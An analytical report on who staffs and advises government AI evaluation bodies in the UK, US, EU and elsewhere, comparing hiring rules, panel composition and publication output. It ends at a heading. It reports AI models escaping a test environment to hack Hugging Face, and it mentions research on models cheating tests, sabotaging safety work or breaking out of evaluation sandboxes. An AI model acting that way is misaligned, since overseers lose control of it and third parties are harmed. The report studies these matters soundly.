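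The "technology specialist" label covers ten sub-profiles. Most are in technical fields such as machine learning, software, security, safety testing and computing hardware. One is for "sociotechnical specialists", who run experiments and surveys on how AI affects society, and the Commission explicitly invites social scientists to apply for it. Another covers forecasting and the economics of AI, including game theory. A third is for experts in a particular area of risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or fundamental rights. A psychologist, an economist and a human rights researcher could therefore all join as technology specialists, though none of the ten sub-profiles is specifically for ethicists.

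The Commission's notice lists the professions wanted for the 40 posts but not how many posts will go to each. The Commission explicitly asks for lawyers, which the British and American adverts did not, most likely because the AI Office has legal powers.

### Pay, procedure and empty posts

Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that recent job adverts for the EU AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap with London and Washington, where technical pay reaches about $195,000, but does little to close the gap with AI companies, whose technical staff can earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, thought the salaries were good by the standards of almost any other sector, but said that for people with AI expertise "they don't compete". András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales.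 The UK institute uses a technical allowance to pay above its own scale, and the Commission has no obvious equivalent.

The office also loses candidates because of its hiring procedure. Applicants for the 2027 posts must register in a central EU database and fill in a separate form for the office. When a post falls vacant, the Commission searches these records and may invite the best matches to a computer-based test, an interview or both. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that hiring took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Britain's institute had obtained its exemption from open competition on the ground that slow hiring loses candidates.

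Applicants for the 2027 posts must also be EU citizens and know a second EU language, whereas the UK institute can hire technical staff from nearly anywhere. Baneth also described an unwritten wish for a spread of the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, considered the pool of European AI talent very small to begin with, and many of the people in it have moved to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

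The citizenship rule has exceptions, but using one can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition, noting that EU rules allow institutions to employ foreigners under certain conditions. She withdrew after objections from President Macron and others, as Kroet recounts. The episode gave officials a reason not to use an exception for an AI scientist, and the Commission said it would prefer a European as its scientific adviser.

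Funding may matter more than any of these rules. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put the office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million the UK institute started with. The comparison is rough because the two sums may not cover the same number of years or the same kinds of work.

The office's two most important scientific posts stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no head from the office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes him as having two decades of experience in digital policy. When he was appointed, the rules for general-purpose models had already applied for four months. The post of lead scientific adviser, who is supposed to guide the testing of models, took even longer to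 fill. The Commission advertised the job at the end of 2024 and received dozens of applications, but had chosen nobody by May 2025.

On 3 August 2026, the day after its enforcement powers began, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Advisor at the AI Office (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Abate is a professor of verification and control at Oxford, and works on how to check that systems which behave partly at random stay within set limits (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). Both vacancies are now filled, one by a policy official and the other by an academic.

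### AI researchers or enforcement lawyers

MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* that the Commission was looking for the office's adviser among its own officials. Petropoulos and Reddel argued against this in autumn 2024 in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They reasoned that nobody yet knows how to establish whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, so the office needs people able to work it out. In their view, such people are rare and mostly work at leading AI companies, and the Commission is unlikely to have one already. They added that these people prefer to work for someone they respect scientifically, which makes the choice of adviser decisive for later hiring.

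Petropoulos and Reddel cite the British and American institutes as proof that governments can hire AI experts. In under three months, the UK institute recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, and the American one soon hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Ten people with just over five years each would reach the British total. That total measures the recruits' experience and doesn't show that their tests were better than those good academics would have written.

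The case for hiring from AI companies is easier to defend when it is limited to specific technical knowledge. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, gave the publication Transformer the example of compute thresholds, which impose stricter duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Someone who has never trained a large model may set the threshold in the wrong place, or may not notice when a developer achieves the same capability by a method the threshold doesn't cover. This knowledge goes out of date within a year or two, and it is most current among people inside the companies. The usual objection to hiring them is that they also bring loyalties and contacts.

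One argument for employing lawyers is that the office has to act on its findings. Before ordering corrective measures, it can open a "structured dialogue", in which a company may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). He notes that this closely resembles how EU competition cases settle. An official who has negotiated such settlements will know which promises are too vague to enforce.

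Christoph's precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, then against TikTok and Meta. The team responsible had years of experience in competition enforcement, but it was also larger than the AI Office's, as Christoph acknowledges, so we can't attribute its speed to experience alone. None of those early cases produced a fine in the first year.

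An incident from July 2026 suggests why legal skill matters even when a problem looks purely technical. OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An engineer could reconstruct what happened, but it was less clear whether the EU could act on it. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and The New York Times, in Uuk's summary, found that the breach fell into a murky area. Someone at the office has to decide where the exemption stops, and a machine learning researcher has no special training for that.

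The two camps agree more than their arguments suggest. Christoph himself considers qualified outside evaluators even scarcer than the office's own staff, and the Commission's case teams assume that both professions are present. But AI scientists are harder to find than lawyers, because the Commission could transfer lawyers from its competition and digital services work and has no similar reserve of AI scientists. If the budget allowed only a few more posts, the technical ones would be harder to fill by any other means.

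The office may have too few people in both professions. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and Voss wanted 200 in the safety and regulation units. With all the posts proposed for 2027, those units would have about 110. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* cites Politico's finding that officials inside the office considered it understaffed. They also thought it lacked enough authority in the EU hierarchy to handle a major crisis, which hiring more staff would not fix.

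The office can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside its staff. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the office's parent department in the Commission, including that department's cybersecurity unit. The office can also appoint members of its scientific panel, most of whom are academics, to carry out evaluations.

### Hosting models in other countries

Governments outside these three have mostly attached their institutes to existing organizations. The choice of host affects an institute's mix of expertise before it hires anyone, because it inherits the host's pay scales, habits and range of professions.

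Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that handles cybersecurity and sets national computing exams. The first director, Akiko Murakami, was a computer scientist who had worked at IBM and then at an insurance company. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics and telecommunications laboratory, and chose Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, to run it. Institutes inside organizations like these get engineers and security specialists almost automatically. Lawyers and policy officials tend to stay in the ministry that oversees the host organization, where they can influence the institute's work without appearing on its staff list.

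Singapore went further and gave the role to a university research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, under the computer scientist Lam Kwok-Yan. University researchers need to publish, and they choose projects partly out of scientific interest, so such an institute might be more willing to share its methods than one staffed from an intelligence service. A university also has philosophers and sociologists who could take part, but a centre for digital trust is likely to ask computer scientists first.

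Canada's institute, also launched in November 2024, belongs to the federal industry department, but other bodies do much of its research. CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics, supports projects that the researchers propose, so they have some freedom to raise subjects that no minister requested. The National Research Council works on the government's priorities. India announced a "hub and spoke" design in January 2025, in which a small centre under the electronics ministry's AI programme works through universities and other partner institutions. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and put it in the industry department, which is closer to the original British model.

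France created INESIA, its institute for evaluating AI, in February 2025, according to *France's Implementation Status*, a guide by the compliance vendor Glacis. INESIA brings together existing organisations, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. As of April 2026 it was still a coordinating body with no legal status (Glacis (2026)). France was the first EU member state to join the international network of AI safety institutes, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, also dates from February 2025 and is also a network, with members such as Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

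A headcount can badly mislead when an institute is a network of organisations, as in France. The central office may consist of a few civil servants who arrange meetings, and counting only them would suggest that policy officials run French AI testing. The people who run the tests are employed by Inria or LNE and may spend only part of their time on the institute's projects. Counting all the staff of the member organisations would produce a much larger error in the other direction. The useful figure would be hours worked on evaluations, broken down by profession, but no government appears to publish it.

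In a network, suggestions for tests have to come from member organisations, whereas in a single organisation even one social scientist on staff can suggest a test to colleagues. If every member of a network is a technical agency or a computer science institute, none is an obvious sponsor for questions about wages or discrimination. However, a government can quickly add a new field by admitting a new member, without recruiting anyone.

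### The bodies side by side

The table gives the latest figures for the three main bodies and the founding arrangements for the rest. The American center still had no leader on 9 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026). "Unknown" means that no reliable public figure was found. A dash means only that the table omits the information, which the institute may well publish.

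| Body | Host | Staff | Technical staff | Director's background | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Cabinet Office | About 200 (June 2026) | Over 100 | Joint directors: a government adviser and entrepreneur, and a career civil servant | Own staff, plus grants to outside researchers |
| US center | NIST, Commerce Department | Unknown, probably a few dozen | Unknown | No permanent director | Own staff, with other federal agencies |
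| EU AI Office | European Commission | 145 (July 2026) | Unknown overall; most of the 38 in the safety unit | Economist and policy official | Own staff, with outside experts if needed |
| France | Network of existing agencies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Member agencies |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | – | Computer scientist (first director) | Institute within the agency |
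| South Korea | ETRI, a state-funded laboratory | – | – | Professor of information security (first director) | Institute within the laboratory |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | – | – | Computer scientist | University researchers |
| Canada | Federal industry department | – | – | – | National Research Council and academics |
| India | Electronics ministry's AI programme | – | – | – | Universities and other partners |
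| Australia | Industry department | – | – | – | – |
| China | Network of existing institutions | – | – | – | Member institutions |

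## Who sits on the advisory panels

Governments publish much more about their outside advisers than about their staff, so advisory panel members are easier to count than evaluation body employees. Selection rules clearly affect where panel members work and which countries they come from. They have less effect on members' disciplines, because the rules often set numbers for nationality but almost never for fields of expertise.

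### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel on 1 June 2026 to advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, chairs the panel. According to the Commission, most members are academics, and the rest come from civil society, independent research bodies or organisations with ties to the public sector.

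The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These were evaluating models, assessing risks, reducing risks, misuse, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies' own systems, dangers that emerge from models' behaviour, and measuring computing power. An economist could apply under model evaluation, which includes economic impact analysis. A human rights lawyer could apply under either model evaluation or misuse, the second of which mentions discrimination and fundamental rights. But none of the areas is specifically law, ethics or social science, and a campaigner or civil servant with no publications would struggle to show scientific impact.

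The law behind the panel, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), is broader and provides for scientific, technical or sociotechnical expertise, including on "fundamental rights and equality, as appropriate". In its call, the Commission sought people to help enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which were about to apply, so the technical slant of the eight areas probably reflects the panel's first task more than a general preference for engineers.

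Nationality rules are much more precise. Each EU country, and each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have between one and three members if it has qualified applicants, and nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. By the Commission's list of nationalities, 49 members come from these countries, one more than the minimum of 48. All 27 EU countries have a member, as do Norway and Iceland. Seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, have reached the limit of three, so none of them could have had another member, however qualified the applicant. The other 11 members come from elsewhere, including Canada, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Applicants for the AI Office's contract posts must be EU citizens, so the panel lets the office use foreign experts whom it could not easily employ.

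Panel members also cannot work for, or have a contract with, a provider of AI systems from the time they apply until their two-year term ends. Earlier jobs do not disqualify them, so a researcher who left an AI company a month before applying would be eligible, though the declaration form asks about employment, consultancy and research funding over the previous five years. The panel can include people who have trained large models, but their inside knowledge will be at least two years old by the end of a term.

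Members' professional networks overlap more than their nationalities suggest. Ten of the 60 members are affiliated with ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel also includes three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. People from the same centre can disagree, but they are more likely to have read the same work and to worry about the same risks.

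The panel's overall mix of expertise may matter less than who handles each task. The Commission, after consulting the chair, can appoint one member as rapporteur to lead a task and two others as contributors, so three computer scientists could prepare an opinion even if the panel had a dozen lawyers. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) describes the panel's two strongest powers, which require larger groups. A majority can issue a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which allows the Commission to use its investigative and corrective powers. A rapporteur with the support of a third of the members can ask the Commission to request information from a company.

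On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control, model monitoring, and AI systems that improve themselves. These subjects match the technical expertise listed in the Commission's call. However, almost any panel would have wanted to discuss loss of control after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

At least one panel member also appears to be on staff. Alessandro Abate became the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor in August, but the Commission's list of panel members still included him on 5 November.

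### The advisory forum and its late start

The EU's advisory forum is meant to represent interests as well as expertise. Under Article 67 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 67 Advisory forum* (2024), the Commission must balance commercial members with non-commercial ones, and small firms with other companies. The Commission says it chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA and three standards bodies have permanent seats. Unusually, the forum guarantees places for particular subjects, although the Fundamental Rights Agency has one seat among nearly 180.

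The forum gives advice when the Commission or the AI Board asks for it, and the Commission must consult it on technical standards. It must meet at least twice a year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). It cannot issue alerts as the scientific panel can, so its members have less power to force an issue onto the AI Office's agenda.

Civil society groups first complained that the forum did not exist. In April 2026, seven months after applications had closed, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and the European Disability Forum, had asked the office several times for a timetable without getting enough information. Their letter, which Statewatch published as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, argued that decisions were meanwhile being made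 mainly between the AI Office and the member states. Influencing those talks takes contacts in Brussels, which groups working with the people most affected by AI often lack.

The Commission announced the members on 1 June, and the Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026) gave 19 June as the date of the first meeting. This met the signatories' main request, but the timing alone does not show that their letter caused it. Applications for the scientific panel had also closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced both bodies on the same day, so the delay does not show that it gave civil society a lower priority than scientists.

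The same wait harmed the forum's work more. The scientific panel was in place two months before the Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, but the forum missed the discussions in early 2026 on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk uses of AI and on amendments to the Act. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on those amendments on 7 May.

The complaint then shifted to the forum's composition. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which coordinated the letter and has a representative on the forum, counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) contrasts this share with the balance that the Act requires. The figure is worrying but doesn't prove that the Commission broke the rule, because academics can also count as non-commercial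 members and ECNL gave no separate figure for them. Many trade associations are also registered as non-profits, so legal form is only a rough guide to which members are non-commercial. In July ECNL was still waiting for the forum's rules of procedure and the choice of its co-chairs, which could affect civil society's influence as much as the number of seats.

### The International AI Safety Report

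The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what AI can do and what risks it poses. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers working under Bengio as chair, 24 senior advisers, and an expert panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The UK institute supplies nine people to the secretariat, so a government evaluation body helps run the project, but the writers have full discretion over the text.

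The table below compares the writers with the government nominees and the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Each person counts once, under the main employer or job in the official list. The nominees are the 31 people named in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025, when two more were still to come.

| Main employer | Report writers | Government nominees | UN panel |
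|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 18 | 6 | 29 |
| Government or intergovernmental body | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Company | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Think tank, non-profit or specialist research group | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| News outlet, independent, other or unclear | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 33 | 31 | 40 |

Some nominees were hard to classify. Ireland's nominee, for example, works for a state research funder and counts as a government official. South Korea's nominee counts as unclear because the notice gives him the same job title as Nigeria's nominee, probably through a copying error.

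Governments that may nominate anyone tend to nominate officials. The 19 include science advisers, heads of national AI programmes and a director general for foreign relations. At least two nominees, from Italy and the United States, are legal specialists. The American is a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. By February 2026, the printed list of nominating governments included all of the 33 countries and organisations in the earlier notice except the United States.

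These officials probably have little effect on the report's content. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to do with it. The panel also has a diplomatic purpose. Its members promote the findings in their own countries, and an official with access to ministers may do that better than a professor.

None of the writers has an AI developer as their listed employer. Companies take part as reviewers instead, and 18 commented on the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. About 30 civil society organisations also commented. A third of the writers come from think tanks and specialist groups, several of which, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI, work mainly on the risks of advanced AI.

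The report's scope has narrowed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable models. Bengio writes in his foreword that, after consultation, the team wanted to complement other work, including the UN panel's. Two facts support this explanation. The new edition kept its chapter on jobs and has one on human autonomy, neither of them a typical engineer's subject. The senior advisers also included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, so the project still had people who could advise on wider social questions. Even so, the writers' interests may have made the narrower scope easier to accept.

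### The UN's scientific panel

Bengio's explanation leaves much of the work on rights, fairness and privacy to the UN panel, whose members are mostly computer scientists. Of the 40 members in the UN's *Panel Members*, 33 have technical backgrounds, counting each person under the main field of training or work in their biography. Four do not: the journalist Maria Ressa, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, the children's rights researcher Sonia Livingstone, and Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI governance. Three are hard to classify, including a physician who is now a chief AI officer and a former chief economist who leads the development of a language model. None of the biographies mentions legal training or a career in defence or intelligence.

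Counting members by discipline understates the panel's interest in social questions. Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist at Princeton, studies AI's effects on society, and several other technical members work on responsible or human-centred AI. The panel can probably examine whether a hiring tool discriminates, but it has fewer members trained to judge whether that discrimination breaks human rights law. It may consult outside experts.

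More than 2,600 people applied in an open call, so a shortage of candidates probably doesn't explain the lack of lawyers. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the selectors first looked for "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields", then considered interdisciplinary perspective, geography, gender and nominations from governments. The panel has no more than two members of any nationality, and 19 of the 40 are women. No similar figure exists for disciplines. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which both specialise in technology, and UNESCO.

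The UN also has a looser rule on company ties than the EU. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, but they can keep their jobs. Five work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Two others hold senior posts at smaller firms, and at least three of the panel's academics have helped found companies. The EU's rule would exclude at least the employees of AI developers. The UN panel gains members with current knowledge of the industry, but it also lets companies' employees help assess the risks of their employers' products.

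The UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American delegate argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate but did not dispute the members' qualifications. Ukraine abstained and complained that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest because of his links to a state-owned bank. His employer was already public knowledge, so disclosure would not have answered the objection.

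### The UK institute's advisory board

Britain's board is much smaller and closer to the security services. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* reported that in September 2023 the government named seven members to the board of the taskforce that became the institute. Three were senior national security officials: the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers, Bengio and Paul Christiano. The others were Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparing the Bletchley summit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor.

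The UK government said it chose a doctor because it wanted someone who could speak about the use of AI "on the frontlines of society". It gave no seat to a lawyer, an ethicist or an academic social scientist. A 2024 progress report from the AI Security Institute still described the board as made up of national security, technical "and other specialists". By 2026 the institute's web page described it as "national security and machine learning leaders" and named only Bengio. The doctor may have left, or the institute may only have shortened the page.

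Ministers who choose their own advisers can pick people who suit the job they have in mind. The government had already decided that frontier AI was partly a security problem when it appointed the board's three security officials, whose backgrounds suit an institute that studies cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. These officials may have influenced the institute's access to intelligence and secure facilities more than its research agenda.

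By September 2026 Clifford, one of the original seven, had a new lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to go on chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about this that month, calling it "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Her letter did not mention the institute's board. A job at Anthropic would have disqualified him from the EU's scientific panel.

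The main rules compare as follows:

| Panel | Who chooses the members | Company employees | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel (60) | Commission, after an open call | Barred if the company provides AI | One to three per country; four-fifths from the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein |
| EU advisory forum (174, plus five permanent) | Commission, after an open call | Allowed, balanced against non-commercial members | Geographical balance is an aim |
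| Safety Report nominees (31 named in July 2025) | Each government or organisation | Allowed | One per country or organisation |
| UN panel (40) | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Allowed, with disclosure | No more than two per nationality |
| UK institute's board (seven in 2023) | UK government | Unknown | Unknown |

The panels also overlap more than the table shows. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, belongs to the EU's scientific panel and advises the UK institute. Three other members of the EU panel, Maksym Andriushchenko, Charlotte Stix and Fredrik Heintz, helped write or advise on the 2026 Safety Report. Two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to that report, and a third, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to it. If all these bodies warn about loss of control, a government should not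 treat the warnings as independent confirmation of each other.

### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, involved a much wider group of people than any of these panels. According to the European Commission, the AI Office's task is to draw up such codes with leading developers, scientists and other experts. Kroet reports that the Commission appointed 13 experts for the work in September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops.

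The experts' backgrounds, the wording of the Act and lobbying could each have influenced the text. The Act entered into force in August 2024, before the experts began, so its wording can explain what the drafts had in common but not why they changed. The same is true of the experts' training if the same people stayed throughout. Comments arrived between drafts, so they are a likelier source of the changes.

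The clearest sign of outside influence on the Code is its delay. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, and an official blamed requests to extend the consultations. By then, publishers had criticised the drafts' treatment of copyright, and large American technology companies had called the drafts restrictive and a burden on innovation. The finished Code has separate chapters on copyright and on safety and security, but these complaints do not prove that either group changed the text. Showing that would require a later draft that adopted something a group had requested and the experts had previously left out. Even then, the experts may simply have found the argument convincing. The consultation explains the delay better than the experts' backgrounds or the Act's wording do, but the delay did not necessarily weaken the Code.

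## What the bodies publish, compared with who works there

If the mix of expertise at an evaluation body affects its work, the effect should be visible in what it publishes. Nobody appears to have tested this by classifying both an institute's staff and everything it publishes. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) described the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical government institutions, without basing this on a count.

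The nearest thing to a coding study is *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which records what each of ten institutes did in the three joint exercises that their international network has published. It covers how far each institute decided what to test, and whether it controlled the computers, money and access to models that the tests required. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's staff began by annotating results and later wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no document shows them running a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Knowledge of a language or a type of crime thus let an institute take part, but did not give it control over the rules. The study did not record anyone's profession, so it can't show whether a body with more social scientists designs different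 tests.

### A count of recent publications

A small count gives a rough idea of how closely the subjects these bodies publish on match their teams. It covers every post on the AI Security Institute's blog from 30 September 2025 to 26 October 2026, and every item since the same starting date on NIST's list of news from the US center. Each post or item counts under one subject, judged from its title and summary. Assessments of named Chinese models have their own category, whatever skills they tested, and a tool built for one subject counts under that subject. Partnerships, grants, annual reviews and reports on many subjects count as general.

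NIST's list has no dates but runs from newest to oldest. Its latest item is open for comment until February 2027, so the American column may extend a few weeks beyond the British one. The table matches subjects to teams mostly by the teams' names.

| Subject | UK posts | Nearest UK team | US items | Nearest US team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, control and autonomy | 14 | Alignment; red team; cyber and autonomous systems | 0 | Agent Security |
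| Methods, tools and standards | 10 | Core Technology | 7 | Applied Systems; Partnerships |
| Cyber | 8 | Cyber and autonomous systems | 0 | Cyber experts |
| Influence on people | 4 | Human Influence | 0 | None known |
| Work, crime and everyday use | 4 | Societal resilience staff | 0 | None known |
| Safeguards against misuse in general | 2 | Red team | 0 | None known |
| Chemical and biological | 2 | Chemistry and biology | 0 | Chemical and biological security |
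| Chinese models | 1 | None known | 5 | Frontier Assessment |
| Rights and bias | 0 | None known | 0 | None known |
| General | 10 | – | 2 | – |
| Unclear from the summary | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| Total | 55 | – | 15 | – |

Of the 45 British posts with a specific subject, almost a third are about alignment, control and autonomy. These include studies of models that cheat on tests, sabotage safety research or try to break out of the closed environments evaluators run them in. Posts about influence, work, crime and everyday use together make up 18 per cent. The American items are all about either standards or Chinese models.

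Some of these figures depend on the counting rules. The US center's December 2025 assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, is missing from NIST's list, and including it would raise the total for Chinese models to six. The two bodies jointly tested a later model, Kimi K3, and both published the result. That test covered only hacking, so it could instead be counted in the cyber row of both columns. With these changes, the British body's publications would still cover a much wider range of subjects than the American center's.

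The number of posts a team publishes is a poor measure of how much work it does. The British institute has a whole team for chemistry and biology, but it published only two posts on the subject in 13 months, both on 26 October 2026. One examined whether developers can make biological models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The other examined whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools. A team that persuades a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax cannot publish everything it learns, and The New York Times reports that the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. A count of publications will therefore understate the work of biologists and security specialists more than that of people who study chatbots and voters. The American count is also incomplete because the center had stopped publishing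 its research by November.

Neither body published anything mainly about rights or bias, and neither has a known team working on them. This is the clearest match between staffing and output in the table, but the same instructions could explain both the lack of publications and the lack of known teams.

### Testing Mythos for hacking skills

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute had special access to the model and published its findings, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, six days after Anthropic announced it. Staff began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker finds and exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level attempts. A year earlier, no model could complete any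 challenge at that level.

Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps. The staff had therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the skills involved, including scouting the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Mythos finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

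Designing this network and interpreting the results required people who know how intruders behave once they are inside a network. Mythos failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never had a proper chance to attack the industrial equipment, but someone who looked only at the score might have concluded that it couldn't attack such equipment. The AI Security Institute reported in May that a newer version of the model completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts.

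The simulated networks have no defenders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute plans to add monitoring and hardened systems. For that it will need people who have experience defending networks as well as attacking them. Its tests also stop when the attack succeeds. Estimating an attack's effect on a hospital or a payroll office would take knowledge of how those organisations work, which penetration testers don't necessarily have.

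One body's results can also depend on another body's specialists. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used "The Last Ones" to compare the Chinese model with American ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The two bodies published these results jointly, but British staff had built the network. The US center's staff also run many of their own tests with Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. The center's publications are therefore an imperfect guide to its own expertise, because they partly reflect the British institute's.

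### Experiments on political persuasion

The British institute's research on persuasion needed a different combination of skills. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model that was trying to change their minds. The researchers measured the effect by comparing these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies.

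Chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared would be most effective, added less than half a point. Extra training for persuasion usually helped more. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

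Social scientists would know how to write a balanced set of issues, randomise the strategies and measure whether changes in opinion lasted. The team also needed engineers, because it retrained models with up to 405 billion parameters and built another model to predict which reply would change a person's mind. This may be why the Human Influence team advertised for an engineering lead in October. Five of the paper's ten authors listed the institute as an affiliation and the other five worked only at universities, so the institute could do the research without employing every specialist it needed.

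A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested whether skilled people could persuade better than AI. Its four experiments compared AI with members of the public, competitive debaters and professional canvassers. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who included four world champions. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

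The researchers then made the AI write at the length and speed of a debater, which cut its average reply from 294 words to about 50. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. A simple contest would have shown that AI wins, but this extra condition helped explain that it wins because it can deliver far more information in the same conversation. The design also matters for policy, since limiting message length or speed might reduce chatbots' persuasive power more than banning personalised arguments would.

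### An American assessment of a Chinese model

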